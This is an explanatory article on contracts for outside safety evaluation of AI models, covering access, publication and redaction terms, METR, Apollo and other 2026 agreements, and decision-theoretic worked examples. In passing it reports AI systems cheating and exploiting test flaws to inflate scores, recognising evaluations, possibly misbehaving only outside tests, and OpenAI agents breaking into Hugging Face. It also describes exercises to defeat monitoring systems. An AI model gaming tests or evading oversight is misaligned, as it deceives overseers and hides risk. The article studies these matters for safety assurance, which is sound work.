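# Contracts for outside safety evaluation of AI systems: what each party learns, and what it is paid to find out

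## What is an AI safety evaluation contract, and what can it change?

In an AI safety evaluation contract, an AI developer agrees to let an outside organisation test a model or inspect the developer's safety practices. The tests address questions about serious harm, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it would evade its developer's monitoring.

Three parties have a stake in an AI safety evaluation. The *developer* builds the system and controls access to it. The *evaluator* is an outside organisation that assesses the system, such as METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; or one of two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *relying party* acts on the evaluation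 but did not carry it out. It may be a company deciding whether to buy the system, an insurer setting a premium, a regulator or the public. Relying parties seldom sign the contract, so what they learn depends on terms that the developer and evaluator negotiated.

### The six terms

A contract of this kind settles six matters: scope, access, time, payment, publication, and what follows from the result.

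A contract's scope sets which questions the evaluator may ask. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company divided outside testing of GPT-5 among several groups, covering topics that included long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. A clean result on one topic is not evidence about the others.

Access covers what the evaluator can see and use. The most limited form is sending questions to the finished model. Broader access can include a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), training data, internal documents and conversations with staff. What an evaluator can do with this access also depends on time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the three outside researchers who investigated had a total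 of six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, and states that no payment depends on the result. Some assessors decline the compensation. METR accepts none for assessing risk, though developers do give it access to models and tokens, the units of text they use to measure model use.

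The publication clause determines whether anyone outside the contract can learn the findings. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, the evaluator needs OpenAI's written approval of the text before publishing for research purposes. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement, so an outsider who finds no report may be unable to learn which clause, if any, is the reason.

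The last term sets the consequence of the results. A contract can oblige the developer to delay a release if the model fails, or leave the decision entirely to the developer. OpenAI's excerpts cover publication and confidentiality but not consequences.

### From informal pilots to signed terms

The practice began with very few of these terms in place. In the summer of 2022, Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI and founded the group that became METR, in part because, as TIME reported, she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations. Her group tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR later called this work informal pilots and asked people not to describe it as auditing. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal agreement that its findings would inform the decision to release.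 The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks), and they never had the version OpenAI released, which included improvements relevant to the abilities they were testing for.

Government institutes then signed voluntary agreements too. By September 2025 OpenAI had worked with CAISI for more than a year, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Around the same time outsiders began to see internal documents. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees for a review of its first report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than its earlier engagements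 had.

METR's list of publications for 2026 includes four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two three-week exercises in which staff tried to defeat a developer's system for monitoring its own AI agents. That October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, as reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

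### Three kinds of work

Developers buy different kinds of work under these contracts. A report on third-party assessment from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, sorts this work by its function for the developer.

Some evaluators check an assessment the developer has already made, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation. They may re-run the developer's tests, examine whether the tests measure what they are meant to, or check the reasoning from results to conclusion. Before releasing the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate the worst case. Few organisations outside the large developers could have repeated that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods over several weeks, and it changed the final procedure in response. In another case, METR (2026)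 reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research. In the original version of its review, METR judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents describe how a safeguard should work, and a reviewer who checks only the documents cannot see how it performs under attack. To find that out, a developer has to buy independent testing, which the Forum classifies under robustness. The evaluator uses its own methods or attacks the safeguards as a malicious user would. This requires more hands-on access, sometimes to a version of the model with fewer protections, and the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill.

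The Forum's third function, supplementation, means producing evidence that the developer lacks the expertise or staff to produce. For example, OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of its models that refuses nothing, and to score how much the answers would help a novice. Such work may be excellent, but the developer uses it as one input to its own assessment. A relying party who hears that "outside experts took part" learns little about whether any of them agreed with the developer's conclusion.

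The Forum's classification is not the only one. In notes on the website LessWrong, Buck, of the research organisation Redwood Research, divides the work into generating facts and analysing evidence. Re-running a developer's test, which the Forum counts as confirmation, generates facts under this division, while reading a risk report and judging its logic is analysis. Buck doubts that one organisation should always do both, because the skills differ. He also expects outsiders to generate only a small part of the facts that matter, so an analyst will mostly reason from what the developer reports.

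It therefore matters how much of the evidence the reader sees. An analyst may publish the facts along with the conclusion, or may see confidential facts and publish only the conclusion. Buck calls the latter "evidence-laundering" and says he doesn't mean it as an insult. This arrangement lets a developer disclose more to the analyst than it would to the public. The drawback is that relying parties have to trust the analyst's judgement, since they cannot repeat the reasoning.

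### What the parties do not know

*Private information is* knowledge that one party already holds and another lacks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also chose to tell METR about misbehaviour inside the company. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on the information it had shared. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

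Other facts are unknown to everyone until someone pays to discover them. Economists call this spending *information acquisition*. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an example. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but people then reviewed the model's work and found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI could not have disclosed the lower figure before the review because it did not yet exist.

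*Hidden effort* arises because whoever pays for an evaluation can rarely judge how well it was done. This is especially hard to judge in elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. In UK AISI's tests of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of that range, as OpenAI notes. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator used too small a budget.

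A contract can at least fix a token budget, and the developer can count the tokens. It is harder to specify how persistent the evaluators must be. In 2025 a CAISI team found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI, the team at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but further analysis proved this wrong. If the team had stopped a little earlier, it would have delivered an honest and reassuring report, and OpenAI could not have known that the report was premature.

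### What a result is worth

Evaluation costs money and delays products, so it needs some measure of benefit. Decision theory offers one. The value of an evaluation is the expected payoff of the best decision made with the result, less the expected payoff of the best decision made without it:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid r]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

Here *a* is an action, such as releasing the model or delaying it, *r* is the result of the evaluation, and *u(a)* is the payoff from the action. The formula leaves out the price of the evaluation, which is subtracted afterwards. If every possible result would lead to the same action, the two terms are equal and the evaluation's value is zero, however accurate or interesting the findings are.

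In this example, a model has a serious flaw with probability 0.2, and all sums are in millions of dollars. Releasing the model with the flaw causes harm of 500. Delaying the release for repairs costs 40 and prevents the harm, even if no one knew about the flaw beforehand. A perfect test costs 5.

| Policy | Cost if flawed (0.2) | Cost if sound (0.8) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 500 | 0 | 100 |
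| Delay without a test | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Test, then delay only if flawed | 45 | 5 | 13 |
| Test, then release regardless | 505 | 5 | 105 |

Without a test, society's best policy is to delay every release, at a cost of 40 each time. With the test, it delays only when necessary, and the expected cost falls to 0.2 × 40 + 5 = 13. The test result is therefore worth 32 before subtracting the test's price of 5, and 27 after. All of that gain comes from the four cases in five in which the model is sound and can be released immediately. The test provides the same safety as constant delay at a lower expected cost. If the developer would otherwise have released the model untested, the test saves 87, nearly all of it in avoided harm.

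The last row of the table shows an evaluation that changes no decision. If the developer will keep to its launch date whatever the evaluator finds, society pays 5 for the test and still bears the full expected harm of 100. According to a summary by UK AISI, France's national institute for AI evaluation says that evaluators short of time and computing power should first determine whether a result is relevant to a decision.

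The same result can also be worth different amounts to different people. An insurer that would refuse to cover a flawed model gains from a finding the developer already knew, but only if the publication clause allows the finding to be disclosed. Access, time and payment affect a result's value through its accuracy. Suppose that the test misses some share *f* of flawed models, its false-pass rate, and never fails a sound one. The expected loss from testing and acting on the result is then 13 + 92*f*. At a false-pass rate of about 0.29, the test does no better than always delaying release. Above about 0.35, as when weak elicitation causes an evaluator to miss four flawed models in ten, the test would be worthless even if it were free. The chance of a flaw after a pass would still be above 8%, so the expected harm of release would exceed 40 (8% of 500), which is the loss from a delay. A rational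 society would therefore delay despite the pass.

These calculations assume that the flaw does not change in response to testing. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this assumption matters, using the example of a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time in every setting, a clean run, with no insecure code in any test, would bring the odds of misalignment below 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use and misbehaves only in real use, a clean run gives no information about whether the assistant is misaligned, however many tests the company runs.

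It is uncertain how close current models come to this. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, the model still answered correctly, even though 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an evaluation.

Kovařík and colleagues see much room for game-theoretic models of AI evaluation. They point out that economists have already studied monitoring, testing and the relation between a principal who pays and an agent who does the work, but that those results still have to be applied to AI. Much of the theory relevant to evaluation contracts therefore comes from other markets, such as auditing, credit rating and insurance. Firms in those markets do deceive their inspectors. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software deliberately written to recognise an emissions test and reduce emissions while it ran. An AI model may come to recognise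 tests without anyone intending it, and where that is possible, figures borrowed from the older markets are more likely to overstate the value of a pass than to understate it.

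## What do current contracts let evaluators see and publish?

The value of a passing result depends on what the evaluator could examine, and outsiders can judge that only from what the evaluator may publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each settled new terms on access and publication as they started programmes of *embedded evaluation*, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems and employees.

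Developers control publication through either an *approval right*, which lets them block a report entirely, or a *redaction right*, which lets them remove particular information from a report but not block it. OpenAI still held an approval right over the text when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. By November, both companies had accepted a redaction right instead for at least some evaluators.

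### The October negotiations

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

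The companies said they worried that embedded staff might carry trade secrets to a rival. The parties discussed two precautions. The developer's employees could watch the embedded team at work, or an evaluator embedded at one developer could be barred from working at another at the same time. Either precaution would reduce what the evaluator learns, because employees are likely to be less frank in front of a colleague, and an evaluator tied to one developer can't compare it with others. METR later signed with both companies, so if a ban on simultaneous work exists, it does not cover whole organisations.

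Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

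Even if OpenAI's reply is accurate, it could still have a great deal of control over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw a contract, of a kind that developers already use with some evaluators, that bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The clause's effect depends on what counts as confidential. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts include even the outputs of unreleased models, so an evaluator who spends months working with such a model learns little that is not confidential. The developer could then remove most of a report without ever refusing to approve it.

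No outside standard settled what evaluators could see and publish. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document that President Trump and AI executives signed in late September, lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but does not specify how to carry it out. Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed, asking for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

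### Anthropic's three tiers

According to Reuters, Anthropic announced terms on 15 October that sort evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may make redactions. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second tier.

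METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

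This right to object discourages Anthropic from redacting a passage that is merely embarrassing, because METR can tell readers that it sees no good reason for the cut. Objecting does not restore the passage, however, and the right's value also depends on whether METR is willing to use it against a company whose cooperation it needs next year. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up for their privileged access.

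Three kinds of material remain closed even to METR: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Withholding customer data protects people outside the company. Withholding privileged information could matter after an incident, since a developer that has its lawyers run the internal investigation may be able to claim privilege over much of what they write. Architecture is a trade secret, but it also bears on safety because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears as readable text, and several of the evaluations described below depend on reading that text.

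SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider wider access and publication rights after this review. Anthropic is also negotiating an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to cover model evaluations and adversarial testing. A first-tier evaluator has a reason to please Anthropic, because Anthropic alone decides who moves up. Anthropic says new evaluators start in the lower tier because they need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship.

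The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish limits on access and redactions, and let assessments come out promptly. Timing matters because, without a deadline for the redaction review, a developer with no veto can still hold a report back until the model it covers has been replaced.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

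Apollo has the most detailed terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- training did not reward the model for subversion, meaning covert work against its developer's intentions
- strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring subversion out
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally
- if a model did reason its way to subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

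For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), relevant training data, records of interventions during training, and its monitoring systems along with the behaviour they flagged. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold material from the start on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property.

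METR's task at OpenAI is narrower than its task at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a stage of training in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can sample checkpoints, read transcripts of the model's attempts, examine the monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less expansive than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. The two have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

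Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks studying the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The two parties intend to do a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would get deeper access and information on how test results inform release decisions. That information would address the previous section's question of whether a result can change a decision at all.

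The fourth agreement is with Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting the internal workings of models. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

A dash in the table means the quoted company announcements and the press reports above don't mention that term. The last row covers an older agreement between Anthropic and METR, under which METR produced the November assessment described below.

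| Agreement | Access | Excluded material | Duration | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Material for one narrow question | – | – | Only with Anthropic's approval | – |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | – | – | No approval needed | Anthropic may redact; evaluator may object publicly |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Six staff; systems access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | – | No approval needed | Narrowly defined; METR may object publicly |
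| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, checkpoints, training and monitoring records, selected staff | What OpenAI withholds for infeasibility, security or intellectual property | Four months | Two reports; limits on use of staff conversations | Confidential information, including evidence, but not for being unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Other training runs | – | – | – |
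| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents, approved researchers | – | Six weeks; about eight more intended | No public results on internal-only models | – |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals and training runs | – | – | Mainly to OpenAI; some findings public | – |
| Anthropic and METR, older terms | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Particularly sensitive topics | 12 August to 29 October | Overall conclusions free | Any non-public information; METR may disclose that redaction took place |

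### Does OpenAI's programme meet its pledge?

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

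OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are evaluating. In its announcement, the company described balancing access against security and confidentiality. ITPro reported that OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. Those commitments are looser than Altman's pledge.

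The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Someone who can speak only to approved colleagues, about one training run, and without Slack does not have an employee's access. In its reasons, OpenAI explains why a first phase might be small but does not claim that these terms are employee-like. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which is a month older, also weakens the argument that a developer could not yet go further.

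A narrow scope can still yield strong evidence on the question it covers. If a model learned to deceive its monitors during the largest training run, that run's transcripts and checkpoints would be the most likely place for METR to find traces of it. But a narrow scope keeps evaluators from finding unexpected problems elsewhere. Von Arx makes the same point about interviews, in which employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing.

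### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an *attestation*) or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish if it finds one. If it can't access the right records, it must ask OpenAI to attest. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but readers won't learn that the monitor was off.

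There is a fair reason for such a rule, because employees misremember and speak about systems they know only in part, and a published remark could mislead readers who take it for the company's position. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging statement out of the report if it accepts a vague note about a declined attestation. OpenAI will face this choice more often if the access clause lets Apollo consult fewer records, because more of Apollo's findings will then need OpenAI's confirmation.

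OpenAI also chooses which of its employees the evaluators may speak to. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so that employee cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI told the radio network NPR that evaluators can ask to talk to more employees and request official statements about things they learn informally.

These clauses came a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company told him, orally and without details, that it was firing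 him for how he communicated with METR, which he said was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three said in an open letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

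OpenAI gives a different account. It said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company gave no further details in public, but it told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

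Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received it. Either way, the effect on what other employees tell evaluators may be similar. If OpenAI is right, its staff have seen that a mistake in handling information can end a career, and if the researchers are right, staff may lose their jobs without crossing any line they could have known about. The safest course for an employee in both cases is to tell an evaluator less. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues, whom they knew well, had already become afraid, though this is only one side's account.

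Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. This was one of their fears that did not come true, at least not fully. On 22 October METR published the results of a test of OpenAI's monitoring, and in November OpenAI signed a new agreement with it. All three former employees still regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argue that the terms let OpenAI easily hide what it wants to.

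### What METR's reports of 2026 disclosed about redaction

METR worked under several different publication clauses during the year, and what each report told its readers about redaction varied accordingly.

For the May *Frontier Risk Report*, the four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies kept the power to approve which non-public information METR disclosed. METR also wrote private reports for them. It stated at the front of the public report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

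Companies could also leave this exercise silently. This probably made them easier to recruit, because joining did not risk a public withdrawal. Four companies stayed to the end, but because exits were silent, the public cannot know whether another one started, disliked what METR was finding and left. The next section explains why a developer might find that worthwhile.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a report can depend on how long evaluators have access. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They noticed gaps in the data and pointed them out, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

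OpenAI removed non-public information from that report. METR and Redwood said that they also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was cut. More troublingly, they disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report. No contract required this restraint, and a ban on vetoes would not have prevented it.

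Evidence can also stay out of sight if a developer leaves it out of the document that the evaluator reviews. METR's unfavourable review of Anthropic's February risk report appeared together with a second version, which took account of changes that Anthropic planned. An appendix explains the differences, and METR promised a further update if the final text changed its opinion, so the criticism stayed on the record. But Anthropic's report relied on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not judge whether leaving this material out was appropriate. Because there were no redactions for METR to comment on, a reader might have assumed that the evidence was public.

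### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

The most revealing case is an assessment that METR conducted at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published on 5 November. METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI development. If the effect is large, dangerous capabilities could arrive suddenly, before anyone has built safeguards for them.

This work began before Anthropic's embedded programme and ran under older terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, say whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and state whether the findings depended to a notable extent on the redacted information. METR describes these terms in its summary of the redactions, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

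METR saw a great deal. Its list, as quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models
- computing budgets and headcount
- surveys of how much faster staff thought they worked with AI
- about 15 interviews with key employees, on a broad agenda fixed in advance that left out the most sensitive topics.

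Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it considered the information too sensitive. Two of its researchers also spent substantial time collecting data and discussing the analysis with METR.

For its central measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's best scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

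METR itself was more cautious. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

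Internal access raised METR's estimate above the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that an outsider with only the released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with the model called Mythos.

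METR acknowledges that the benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so they may overstate progress on messier work. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look fast by comparison. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months. Staff surveys suggested much larger effects, with users of the strongest internal model reporting that they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into answering the informal polls, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

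On the same day METR published a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, after seeing both the public version and a private one. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August Anthropic had written that AI significantly sped up its research but probably did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

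Comparing the two headline figures directly exaggerates this disagreement, because Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with the company's pace in earlier years. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old pace, and AI makes the work 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. That is still below Anthropic's twofold mark. The dates also differ, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, since the August report covers events only up to 15 July. The charge of understatement therefore depends on the private report and the other internal data, which the public cannot examine.

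### What redaction costs and what it protects

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say only that it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress within 12 months, and that it was not confident of this. A table in the published version shows which evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR concedes that the report is not transparent about its evidence, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

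Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions the same day in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about. He said that METR reached its conclusions completely independently and that many of them match his own.

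In the previous section's worked example, the expected loss from testing and acting on the result is $(13 + 92*f*) million, where *f* is the false-pass rate. Suppose an evaluator reports only its conclusion, and readers think it equally likely that the work was careful (*f* = 0.05) or careless (*f* = 0.55).

Readers who cannot see the evidence must treat careful and careless tests alike. If they act on the result, the average false-pass rate is 0.3 and the expected loss is 13 + 92 × 0.3 = 40.6, slightly more than the loss of 40 from delaying every release without a test. If the evaluator publishes its evidence and readers can tell careful work from careless, they act on the careful result, at a loss of 17.6, and ignore the careless one, at a loss of 45 (40 from the delay plus the 5 already spent on the test). The average loss is then 31.3, so publishing the evidence reduces the expected loss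 by 9.3, even though the evaluator's conclusion is the same with or without it.

In these terms, McCandlish claims that publication would cause harm greater than 9.3 by helping rivals. He could be right about training methods, which a competitor could copy directly. He is less convincing about claims such as the absence of bottlenecks, which readers can't assess without at least an outline of the argument. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month and had commercial reasons to keep its methods secret, whether or not secrecy made anyone safer.

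The evidence could still reach a relying party without going to rivals if a government institute or a legislature read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the report. Neither the old terms nor the reported new ones provide for such a reader.

### What each party learned

METR learned the most from its November assessment. Its team had not expected substantial acceleration, but most of those on the project came to believe in a doubling, though disagreement remained. Their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they received more detailed data, so a shorter engagement might have ended with one of the earlier views.

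Anthropic probably learned less about the pace of its own research, since METR worked largely with data the company already had and reached conclusions McCandlish says he mostly shared. But it gained a public statement from an organisation that readers are more likely to believe than Anthropic itself. Developers seem to learn more when evaluators produce new information. METR says its exercises against internal monitoring systems, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, each uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

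The public received an estimate with an interval, METR's opinion on the causes, and a warning that an official risk report had been too mild. The public also knows that most of the strongest evidence is missing, because METR had secured the right to describe the redactions. OpenAI's four agreements have so far given the public their terms but no findings. If Apollo's four months began at signing, they will end around mid-March 2027, and OpenAI will continue to train and use its models until then.

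## When does a developer gain from not knowing or not telling?

A developer can withhold an unfavourable result if it controls publication, or avoid producing one if it controls access to the system. Whether it gains from doing so depends on what relying parties conclude when they see no result. Two 1981 papers argued that buyers will assume the worst, which would leave a seller little reason to hide anything.

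### Why silence can reveal bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can withhold information but cannot lie. If he says that the box holds at least six, buyers infer exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they infer that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) likewise finds that buyers expect anything a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

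In what economists call *unraveling*, the sellers with the best results disclose them, which lowers the average quality among those still silent. The best of the remaining sellers then disclose too, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

In the worked example, a model has a serious flaw with probability 0.2. Releasing it with the flaw causes $500 million of harm, and delaying it for repairs costs $40 million. Suppose a customer would bear a tenth of the harm, or $50 million, and deducts its expected loss from the price. If the customer knows that the developer has run a perfect test, it deducts nothing when the developer publishes a pass and $50 million when the developer publishes nothing. A developer with a flawed model would rather spend $40 million on the delay than accept a price cut of $50 million, so the customer gets a sound model even if no law requires disclosure.

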